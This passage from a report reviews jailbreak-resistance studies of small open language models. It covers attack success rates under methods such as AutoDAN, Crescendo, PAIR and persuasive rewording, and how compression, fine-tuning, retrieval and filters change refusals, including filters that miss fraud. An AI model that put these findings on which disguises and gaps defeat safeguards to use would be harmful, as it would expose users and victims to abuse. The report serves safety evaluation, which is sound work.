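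Microsoft used a very low threshold for counting a response as harmful, which should have raised its attack success rate, yet its rate is the lowest of the three. The choice of attacks probably affected the rates more than the scoring did, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

### Comparisons that hold up

The most reliable comparison is between two versions of one model tested with the same requests, disguises, number of tries, randomness, standing instructions and judge. The developer still has to check the judge on both versions, because training can change how a model phrases its refusals. Under Niloy and Rahaman's simple judge, the attack success rate was 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, which would suggest a serious decline in safety. Under the content judge, the rates were almost the same, at 17.2% and 18.4%.

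Keeping the result for every request strengthens the comparison further. Suppose an attack works on 90 of 300 requests with the old version and 70 with the new one. If it stopped working on 30 requests and started working on 10 others, a split that uneven would arise by chance in only about two of every thousand tests, assuming the requests are independent. The developer can also examine the 10 new failures, which the overall drop from 30% to 23% does not show.

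Comparing different companies' models in one test is also reasonable but less certain, because an attack may happen to work better on one model and the judge may misgrade another's responses. Two attacks are comparable if they are run on the same model and requests with similar budgets.

Attack success rates from different reports are rarely comparable unless the testers used the same procedure. A pass mark, such as a rate below 5%, also has little meaning unless it specifies the requests, the attacks, the number of tries and the judge, because a developer could otherwise pass by choosing an easier test.

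## Whether small models are easier to jailbreak than large ones

The developer of a 4-billion-parameter model could do much less testing if size had a predictable effect on how easily a model can be jailbroken. There are reasonable arguments both that small models should be easier to jailbreak than large ones and that they should be harder.

A small model may not have learned to refuse harmful requests as reliably as a large one. It has fewer parameters for storing both its general abilities and the many forms a harmful request can take, and its developer may have done less safety post-training. It might then answer even undisguised requests that a larger model would refuse.

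Large models, on the other hand, may be open to attacks that small ones can't understand. Bullwinkel and colleagues say larger models can often read Base64 or pictures made of keyboard characters. A small model that can't decode a request can't comply with it. They call such a model "capability constrained" and think testing it with advanced encodings would probably waste resources. They also found that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which may make a model more likely to follow a jailbreak's instructions too. They don't give success rates to support this, and Microsoft's jailbreak benchmark showed little difference between the three sizes of Phi-3.

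Both arguments could be right if small models fail more often on plain requests and large models fail more often on elaborately disguised ones. The best evidence on small models mostly fits this pattern.

### Fifty-nine small models under twelve attacks

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (March 2025, since revised) tested 59 open models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 70 harmful questions, five for each of 14 kinds of harm, in 12 ways. These included the plain question, jailbreaks written by people, persuasive rewording, Crescendo's gradual conversations, and five attacks that use the model's weights. The researchers switched off random word choice, and a classifier built for HarmBench judged the answers.

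For 61.0% of the models, the average success rate across the 12 attacks was above 40%. Even without a jailbreak, 37.3% of the models gave harmful answers to over half of the questions. Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 were among the few families with average attack success rates between 20% and 40%.

These percentages describe only the models the researchers collected, many of which are now old. Seven of the 59 are versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and six of those seven are among the 22 that failed on most plain questions. The revised study also includes six 2025 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 families. None answered more than 36% of the plain questions, but three still had averages above 40%. Newer small models seem to refuse plain requests much more reliably, but disguises still work on them. Phi-4-mini, for example, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the human-written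 jailbreaks but to 54% of the Crescendo conversations.

### The same family at different sizes

The researchers also ran two larger models through the same tests, so readers can compare sizes within a family. Stability AI makes StableLM, and Alibaba makes Qwen. AutoDAN repeatedly alters human-written jailbreaks, and SimpleAdaptive adds a calculated string of text to a long, elaborate jailbreak.

| Model | Plain question | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | Average of 12 |
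|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2-Chat (1.6B) | 75.7% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| StableLM-2-Zephyr (1.6B) | 61.4% | 74.3% | 67.1% | 63.3% |
| StableLM-2-Chat (12B) | 18.6% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 35.7% | 48.6% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 24.3% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 22.9% | 48.6% | 70.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 20.0% | 10.0% | 95.7% | 40.6% |

The 12-billion-parameter StableLM was far better at refusing plain questions than its two smaller relatives, but it did worse than both against AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive. In the Qwen3 family, failures on plain questions fell with size, while failures under SimpleAdaptive more than doubled. The 4-billion and 14-billion versions had almost the same average failure rate. With 70 questions, a difference of a few percentage points means little, but the difference between 41% and 96% is real. AutoDAN had its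 lowest success rate on the largest Qwen3 model, so more capable models don't fail under every elaborate attack.

Across all 59 small models, size had almost no correlation with the average success rate. The coefficient was +0.11, where 0 means no relationship and +1 means the larger model always has the higher rate. For AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, it was +0.44 and +0.50, so larger models tended to be more vulnerable to these attacks. The correlation with general ability differed more clearly by method. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to fail less often on plain questions (−0.71) but more often under Crescendo (+0.54).

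The researchers attribute most of the differences between models to training data and methods, and some comparisons between models of the same size support this. MiniCPM-2B answered 18.6% of the plain questions after supervised fine-tuning and 45.7% after a further round of direct preference optimisation. The researchers suspect that the extra examples rewarded helpfulness and contained too few refusals. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an average success rate of 28.9%, while two models of the same size trained on reasoning that covered safety had averages of 6.7% and 1.6%.

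Developers rarely publish their full training recipes, so the researchers call their analysis largely observational. Size may also have more effect over a wider range than the 135 million to 5 billion parameters they studied.

### Comparisons with much larger models

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested twelve models with up to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreaks. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 70.8% on the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. On Llama models, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion.

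This is the strongest evidence that small models are easier to jailbreak, but other differences could explain part of the result. The models below 8 billion parameters ran in compressed form on a single graphics card, while outside companies hosted the larger ones and may have added their own filters. The large Llama also came from a different generation than the small ones. The attacks were all static, so the test doesn't show how the large models would have done against an attacker who adapts.

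Five of the small models were also in the 59-model study, so the two sets of results for jailbreaks written in advance can be compared.

| Model | 59-model study | Pal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.9% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.9% | 53.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 28.0% | 25.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.7% | 65.2% |

Phi-3.5-mini was by far the most resistant of the five in Pal's test but the second weakest in the other test. The two tests used different jailbreaks, requests and judges. Pal also left random word choice on for most of the small models but not for Phi-3.5-mini, which may have made it seem more resistant. However, Chouldechova and colleagues found that moderate randomness changes little on a single try. The difference between the two tests' results for this one small model is about as large as the difference Pal found between small and large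 models.

Other researchers have also found effects in both directions. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger Qwen2.5 models were steadily more robust on a set of harmful requests, and that larger models always took more computing power to attack. But *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) found that attacks that depended on the model's reasoning worked better on larger models, including Phi-3-medium, than on smaller ones in the same families. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that larger models were also more vulnerable to attacks calculated from a model's internals. Among the seven models that Niloy and Rahaman tested, larger ones tended to be safer, but seven models are too few to rule out chance.

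Persuasion works on models of many sizes. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) reworded 300 harmful questions using six persuasive strategies, such as citing an authority or offering a logical justification, and translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Four of the five open models they tested, with 4 to 24 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to between 69% and 78% of the prompts. The fifth, a 10-billion-parameter model built mainly for Hindi and English, did so for 39%.

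Two more models were tested only on questions about physical harm. Llama-3.3-70B failed on 46.8% of them and GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model, on 46.1%. The first five models had an average failure rate of about 72% on that kind of harm, so the 70-billion-parameter model did better, but a failure rate of nearly half is still not safe.

Tests of 2026 models don't settle the question either. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored more than 120 models on jailbreak resistance, where higher is better. Qwen3.5-4B scored 98.6 and Qwen3.5-9B 98.8, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 90.2. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 56.8. But in *JailBound* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B had a higher attack success rate than both smaller and larger models in its family. In the same test, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse than the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions. A developer who saw only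 one of these tests could easily misjudge how safe Qwen3.5-9B is.

### Complying without helping

Most of these success rates count a small model's harmful answer the same as a large model's, although the small model's answer may be much less useful to an attacker. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* examined the answers from successful attacks and found that many of the weaker models repeated themselves. One version of TinyLlama, asked how to hurt people, kept repeating one generic phrase. The two larger models gave varied answers that developed logically.

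The smallest model Pal tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, complied with 54% of requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model of that size probably can't provide much accurate information about any of them. A larger model that complied with 8% of the same requests could be more dangerous if its answers were accurate.

Pal also found that 31% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, compared with about 1% for Qwen2.5-72B. A judge may count some of these confused answers as successful jailbreaks. After Pal subtracted all of them from the success rates, the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40% and the large ones about 16%, so confusion doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

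In other tests, a small model looks safer because it gets confused. Crescendo succeeded on less than 10% of questions with the MobiLlama models, which have 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, although they answered more than half of the same questions when asked plainly. The researchers found that such models' answers drifted off the subject when prompts were long or complicated. Weak Punjabi also partly lowered the success rate of Punjabi prompts about illegal activity against one model. When Mondal and colleagues told that model to answer in English, the rate rose from 69% to 82%.

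An incoherent answer can still do harm. A fraudulent letter has to be convincing to work, but a hateful or sexual message can upset a child even if it repeats itself. A judge for small models should therefore give at least two separate scores, one for whether the model complied and one for whether the answer would have helped an attacker or hurt a reader.

### Choosing tests for a small model

Testers should start with plain requests, each repeated many times, because many small models fail them and anyone can type them. It then makes sense to concentrate on harms a small model can actually cause, such as scams, harassment and bad advice. Pal found that ten of the twelve models were weaker on both cybercrime and fraud than on misinformation and weapons, so a test covering only weapons would have missed the worst results.

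The developer can skip encodings that the model can't decode, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, but should first confirm that it can't by asking a harmless question in the same encoding. Parameter count is a poor guide to which encodings a model can decode, because small models keep improving and a 4-billion-parameter model released next year may handle encodings that current models of that size can't.

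Skipping adaptive attacks and long conversations is harder to justify. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on crimes in US law, found that Gemma-2B, the smallest model it tested, resisted attacks better than much larger ones. But it did not run iterative attacks on the open models, for lack of resources. In the 59-model study, a Gemma model of the same size gave harmful answers 1% of the time under jailbreaks written by people and 41% of the time under PAIR, an adaptive attack. A developer that ran only the static attacks would have released that model with far too much confidence in its safety.

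### Predicting susceptibility from a few answers

If a model's size is a poor predictor of how easily it can be jailbroken, its behaviour may be a better one. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, May 2026) proposes estimating how often jailbreaks will succeed on a new model by comparing its answers with those of models already tested.

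The tester sends the new model a small set of prompts for which the older models' answers are already stored. Software converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far apart the models' answers are on average. It uses these distances to place all the models on a map, where models that answer alike sit close together. The new model's predicted success rate comes from its five nearest neighbours.

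A more accurate version also uses the new model's own results on those few prompts. If *h* is the prediction from the neighbours and *s* is the share of the prompts that succeeded on the new model, the estimate is

$$\hat{y} = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)h$$

The weight α depends on the number of prompts. It averaged 17% with a single prompt, when the model's own result provides little information, and 84% with 50 prompts.

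Helm and colleagues tried this on 79 models, treating 50 as already tested and 29 as new, and repeated the split 200 times. They measured how well the method picked out the most vulnerable quarter of models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.25. It scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50, while the full test had 2,622 prompts. Harmless prompts were about as useful as typical harmful ones for placing the models on the map.

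The map helps most when a tester uses very few prompts. Compared with counting successes alone, the combined estimate reduced the average error by about five percentage points with 5 prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50.

The savings for one release candidate would also be small. Helm and colleagues spent about $1,000 on 1.5 million model calls in another part of their work. At that price, sending all 2,622 prompts to a model would cost about $2, plus the cost of judging the answers. The method would be more useful for deciding which models to test first when a developer has hundreds of candidate versions or a company is choosing among many models.

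Predicting a model's overall failure rate from older models can't replace testing it before release. The developer needs to know which requests the model fails on in order to fix those failures, and the overall rate doesn't identify them. The rate also covers only single messages from one fixed collection, so it is a poor guide to how the model handles long conversations or new ways of disguising a request. A candidate trained in an unusual way might also not closely resemble any of the older models.

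### Size is no substitute for a test

Very small models seem more likely to answer plain harmful requests, and a developer can reasonably start with that suspicion. But the suspicion is easy to check, and the differences between models of the same size are too large to ignore. Pal, whose results show the steepest effect of size, also advises against using parameter count as a proxy for safety.

A model's resistance to jailbreaks can vary with its standing instructions, even when its size stays the same. Helm and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, with 100 different sets of instructions, and its success rate ranged from 22% to 80%.

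## Whether a result for the bare model holds after others adapt it

People often change a small open model before using it. A company may write standing instructions for it, add filters, compress it to fit a phone, train it on its own data, or connect it to documents and tools. Any of these changes can affect how often the model gives harmful answers. The most useful experiments test the same small model before and after a single change.

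### Standing instructions

The system prompt, a model's standing instructions, is the easiest thing to change, and changing it can raise or lower the risk. Helm and colleagues' tests of Gemma-3-4B showed that the effect can be large. The instruction that almost entirely stopped Phi-4-multimodal from guessing sensitive facts from a voice named the exact behaviour to avoid. A general instruction to refuse harmful requests may do less, because the model still has to recognise that a disguised request is harmful.

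Models also don't always follow instructions. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, told eleven models to answer questions using only the documents supplied, but the models frequently added information from their training, some of it harmful. A company therefore has to test its instructions against attacks before relying on them.

### Filters

A filter is usually a separate classifier that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it judges harmful. If the bare model fails on 12% of attacks, close to Phi-3-mini's 12.3% in Microsoft's jailbreak scenario, then 120 of 1,000 attacks produce a harmful answer. A filter that stops 90% of those lets 12 through, so the product's failure rate is 1.2%.

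This calculation assumes that the filter works as well on the model's failures as it does on harmful text in general. But a cipher that was missing from the model's safety training may be missing from the filter's training too. If the disguise that fools the model also fools the filter, which then stops only 30% of the failures, 84 get through and the rate is 8.4%. With *p* as the model's failure rate and *c* as the share of those failures that the filter catches, the remaining rate is

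$$p(1-c)$$

The company has to measure *c* on answers that its own model got wrong, because a filter vendor's figure for plainly worded harmful text can be much higher. Attackers will drop the disguises that the filter catches and keep the ones that work, so *c* may fall after launch. Filtering the answers helps because a disguised request often produces a readable answer, but an attacker can also ask for a disguised answer.

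Filters can also miss whole subjects. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) ran three public safety classifiers on the same answers from five open models. For questions about fraud and scams, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of the answers and WildGuard 16.2%, but ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2%. For questions about explosives, ShieldGemma flagged 33.8%, the most of the three. It probably missed fraud because it checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and has no category for fraud. The study used the classifiers as judges, but a company that installed ShieldGemma as its only filter would probably let nearly every scam letter through.

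### Compression

Phones and laptops usually run 4-bit copies of a model, which round each weight to one of sixteen values. A third party often makes the copy with a single command (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*). Many people who think they are running the developer's model are therefore running a version the developer may never have tested.

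Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with compressed copies of each. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and its standard 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. Other compression methods gave different results for the same model.

| Copy of Llama-3.2-3B | Change in share of jailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | −1.3 points |
| 4-bit, standard rounding | −10.3 points |
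| 4-bit, MXFP4 | −16.0 points |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | −5.2 points |
| 4-bit, AWQ | +1.0 points |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | +2.5 points |

The changes for the 8-bit, AWQ and Q4_K_M copies are small enough to be due to chance. The standard 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, produced harmful content more often than the original, but only when Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. In that test, the original produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit copy for 24.2%, according to an automated judge. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19 points, with a wide margin of error. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

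To find the cause, Kaya randomly altered the weights of the two affected models by the same amount as the rounding had. On average, this had almost no effect. The direction of the change seems to depend on the particular rounding errors in each copy, so a developer can't predict it from the number of bits.

Compression also changes which prompts work. Even for the 8-bit copies, whose overall rates barely changed, the judge's verdict differed from the original's on 3% to 10% of the prompts with a prewritten opening. A developer that has fixed a particular jailbreak in the original can't assume a compressed copy will refuse it too.

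Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger losses. He tested 51 combinations of model and format, using plain harmful requests to measure refusals. In nine of them, text quality held up while refusals fell by at least 12 percentage points, so a company that checked only text quality would have missed the loss. The largest drop was in a GPTQ-compressed copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate was 68 percentage points lower than the original's.

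Kadadekar and Kaya report different results for compressed copies of Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies had refusal rates 21 to 23 percentage points lower than the original's, whereas Kaya's copies in those formats complied as often as the original or slightly less often. They used different prompts and probably different conversion software, so they could both be right. One of Kadadekar's other figures is hard to explain. He reports that compression cut Phi-2's refusal rate by 55 points, which means the original refused at least 55% of his prompts, but Microsoft found that it refused only 1.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. That is a very large gap for a difference in prompts to explain.

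Neither study found a large average change in refusals for 8-bit copies or for copies in Q4_K_M, a common format for running models locally. Kadadekar still rejected one of six Q4_K_M copies after his other safety checks.

Other results are just as mixed. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* found that compression made Qwen2.5 models more resistant to the twelve attacks it tested. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that compression raised attack success on a 7-billion-parameter model by 4.4 and 3.0 points on two sets of requests, while a 13-billion-parameter model became slightly more resistant. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) concludes from earlier work that compressing a finished model does not consistently raise or lower safety, but that making compression part of training tends to weaken it.

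Kaya recommends using 8-bit copies where memory allows and comparing every 4-bit copy with its original. The original developer could do some of this by publishing its own compressed versions and testing them too.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

In ordinary fine-tuning, a company trains a model further on harmless examples of the work it wants done. This can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals.

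Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general collections of about 14,600 questions and answers, with anything about safety left out. They then sent the models 440 harmful requests. The models complied more often after training in every case. In the most extreme one, models trained on the same data with different random seeds complied with 73% to 82% of the requests. Compliance rose much less when the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, so new content seems to matter more than retraining itself.

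These results may not show a loss of safety training, though. Fraser and colleagues describe the starting models as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to versions published without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose.

In a later study from the same Canadian research council, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used chat versions and got more varied results. They trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. By the end of training, only Llama-3.2-1B gave more harmful answers on average than before. The two 8-billion-parameter models gave about as many as before, and Qwen3-4B, which had started with a high rate, gave fewer. Harmful answers generally became more common during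 the first one or two passes through the data and then less common, so a company that stops training early might publish a less safe version.

Some of the scores were unreliable. Models trained to answer with one letter, or with yes or no, often answered harmful questions the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a reply such as "B" doesn't help anyone commit fraud. A company that saw only the score would think it had a safety problem when its model had stopped giving coherent answers.

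In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found about 2,700 derivatives of four small models that others had already published, and tested a selection of well-documented ones. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points worse on safety than Meta's chat version, while the Qwen3-1.7B family showed no average decline. One of the eight was Meta's own model from before its chat and safety training. The other seven averaged 3.1 points worse, ranging from 14.2 points worse to 6.2 points better. A copy whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points worse, so the score probably misses a good deal.

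Han and Takahashi also offer a partial remedy. They calculated a small set of weight changes from the original chat model and added it to the model's relatives without retraining. This raised the Llama family's safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the average decline, and barely changed how often the models refused harmless requests. The Qwen family also improved, but with larger side effects.

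*SafeGene* (2026) found that fine-tuning for ordinary tasks often raised attack success rates across five model families, with one average rising from 32.2% to 39.9%. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found no consistent direction of change when it tested methods that train only a small part of a model. The choice of examples also matters. In one comparison in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the attack success rate after training on 100 harmless examples was 83.0% or 54.2%, depending on how strongly the examples conflicted with the earlier safety training.

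*DataShield* (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after harmless fine-tuning. It found that the models still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more inclined to comply with the harmful ones. If this explains why fine-tuned models refuse less often, mixing some examples of refusals into the company's training data should help.

### Retrieved documents

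Many products search a collection of documents and give the model the relevant passages along with the user's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Companies use it to make answers more accurate and current. One might also expect answers to be safer when the collection is trustworthy.

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. With the paragraphs, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Phi-3-medium's rose from 3.5% to 11.7% even when the judges had found the paragraphs safe, and to 49.2% when they had found something unsafe in them. About 95% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs were safe, so Phi-3-medium's overall rate with paragraphs works out at roughly 14%.

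A model can still use safe documents to help someone do harm. In one case, a model used an article about police tracking cars by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. An and colleagues suspect that the request to summarise sources differs from the requests in safety training, so the model prioritises being helpful.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the possible causes by controlling which documents the models received. With the help of a language model, they wrote 346 harmful questions that could all be answered from Wikipedia. They tested each question with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic, and with random documents. The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer.

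| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3 (8B) | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy, and the automated judges rated fewer of the answers as harmful. Even so, a document containing the answer made every model far more useful to someone with a harmful question. Small models often lack the information to help even when they comply, but this is less reassuring when a company's documents can supply it.

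The two studies differ on documents that don't contain the answer. An and colleagues found that most models became less safe even with safe documents, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase in judged harm only for Qwen. An and colleagues used automated judges to decide which documents were safe, and some of those documents may have contained useful details. Rates were low with random documents because models often replied that the documents didn't cover the question.

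Retrieval can also weaken some attacks. An and colleagues found that adversarial prompts that had worked on bare models failed once the documents were added. A test of the bare model can therefore understate the risk from plain questions and overstate the risk from those jailbreaks. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that safety results obtained without retrieval don't carry over to products that use it.

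### Tools

Connecting a tool to the model may leave its refusal rate unchanged, but each failure can do more damage. A 1.2% failure rate might be tolerable if a failure produces an offensive paragraph, but not if it deletes a customer database.

Tools also expose the model to text from untrusted sources, which can contain prompt injections. A developer can test the bare model's resistance to such attacks before release, but how much damage a successful injection causes depends on the permissions and approval steps that someone else will build.

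The experiments on compression, fine-tuning and retrieval didn't give the models tools for taking actions, and most changed only one thing at a time. A real assistant may combine a fine-tuned, compressed model with retrieval, a filter and tools, and nobody can work out its failure rate by adding up the effects measured separately.

### The objection that anyone can remove the safety training

Anyone who holds the weights can also deliberately train the model to stop refusing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that it had reliably undone the safety training of all fifteen open models it tried, which had 7 to 20 billion parameters.

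Most attackers don't need to remove the refusals themselves, because one person can do it and publish the result, as the makers of the Llama copy in Han and Takahashi's sample did. A fraudster who downloads such a copy doesn't need a jailbreak, so the developer's work to lower the original model's failure rate, even from 30% of attacks to 3%, doesn't protect his victims. On this view, a prompt test describes only the default model, which the most determined attackers have little reason to use.

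The objection seems right for those people. The risk they pose depends on how much harm the model can help them do once it complies, which is why OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might before releasing it. A prompt test can still be useful, because many other people use these models too.

### Do people keep the default?

Defenders of prompt testing reply that many users and developers never change the safety training. Someone using a model built into Windows or a web browser is unlikely to replace its weights. A teenager who asks a homework app about self-harm isn't trying to bypass the safety training, and the company behind the app wants the model to respond safely. Some people who want to misuse a model will also give up after a refusal instead of looking for another one. Microsoft similarly says that safety training meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments,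 though it gives no figures.

Nobody reliably knows how many people keep the default, partly because the models run on private machines. It is also unclear what counts as the default. If most local users run 4-bit copies, they have not tried to change the developer's safety training, but their copies may refuse different requests than the released model does. The thousands of published derivatives add to this uncertainty.

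The reply still holds for people who don't want to misuse the model, who are probably the large majority. A low failure rate in the original gives them a better starting point, even if later changes make the model fail more often. The developer should also test the most common compressed copies, so that the results describe what these people actually use.

### Did Phi-3 add any risk?

Microsoft also defended the release of Phi-3 by arguing, in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, that it had no meaningful effect on "marginal risk", because larger, more advanced models and other open information were already available. Marginal risk is the additional harm the release would cause. For example, if a fraudster uses Phi-3 to write a letter they would otherwise have written with another model, Phi-3 adds no marginal risk.

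The argument is persuasive for scam letters in 2024, but the best evidence for it comes from another small model. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was already available and refused far fewer of the unsafe prompts in XSTest than Phi-3-mini did, so a fraudster had little reason to switch to Phi-3-mini.

Larger models are a weaker comparison because a company that runs one on its own servers can log requests and close accounts, and a large open model needs expensive hardware. Microsoft presented Phi-3-mini as competitive with Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5, yet small enough to run on a smartphone. Being able to run a model of that quality privately on a phone may create new opportunities for dishonest users as well as honest ones.

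The argument also becomes less informative as small models improve. Larger models will improve too, so a developer will nearly always be able to point to a more capable one. It could then defend almost any release this way, including the first model that lets someone do serious harm offline on a cheap laptop. Small additions can also add up. Ten developers might each correctly say that their model adds little to the other nine, even though the ten together have made a harmful ability available to everyone.

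A better comparison would be with the most capable models that people can already run privately on the same hardware, with refusals removed from all of them. By that standard, Microsoft's conclusion about Phi-3 was probably right for fraud. That conclusion would need checking again for each new model and kind of harm.

### What Microsoft leaves to other developers

Microsoft expects developers who build on Phi-3 to do a good deal themselves. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* advises them to:

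- consider further fine-tuning, filters on requests and answers, carefully written prompts, and guidance for users;
- test for weaknesses in their users' languages and cultures;
- limit the length of conversations, because the model can become inconsistent in very long ones;
- assess the model again before using it for legal or health advice, or for decisions about credit, jobs or housing;
- tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and give them a way to report problems;
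- make sure that the application complies with the law.

Following some of this advice means more testing. Microsoft recommends fine-tuning to meet a company's safety requirements, but fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. It suggests retrieval to reduce misinformation, but An and colleagues later found that retrieval made Phi-3-medium answer more harmful questions. Both may still be good choices, but a company that makes either change can't rely on Microsoft's original results. In its February 2026 post, Microsoft tells teams to run safety evaluations alongside the usual capability tests whenever they adapt a model.

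The company that adapts the model is therefore responsible for testing the result, which is reasonable because only that company knows which documents, filters and tools it has combined. The test needn't be large. Kaya sent the same 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit copy, which was enough to measure a 10-point change to within about 4 points. A small firm could run the same test on its own version, add some harmless requests, and repeat it with its documents and filter in place.

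Responsibility is harder to assign when several people have changed the model. A hobbyist might fine-tune Phi, a second person might compress that version and upload it, and a company might then put it into an app. Microsoft tested only the original, and the hobbyist and the second person may have tested nothing. The company has the last chance to check the model before it reaches the app's users, but someone who downloads the same file for private use gets it without that check.
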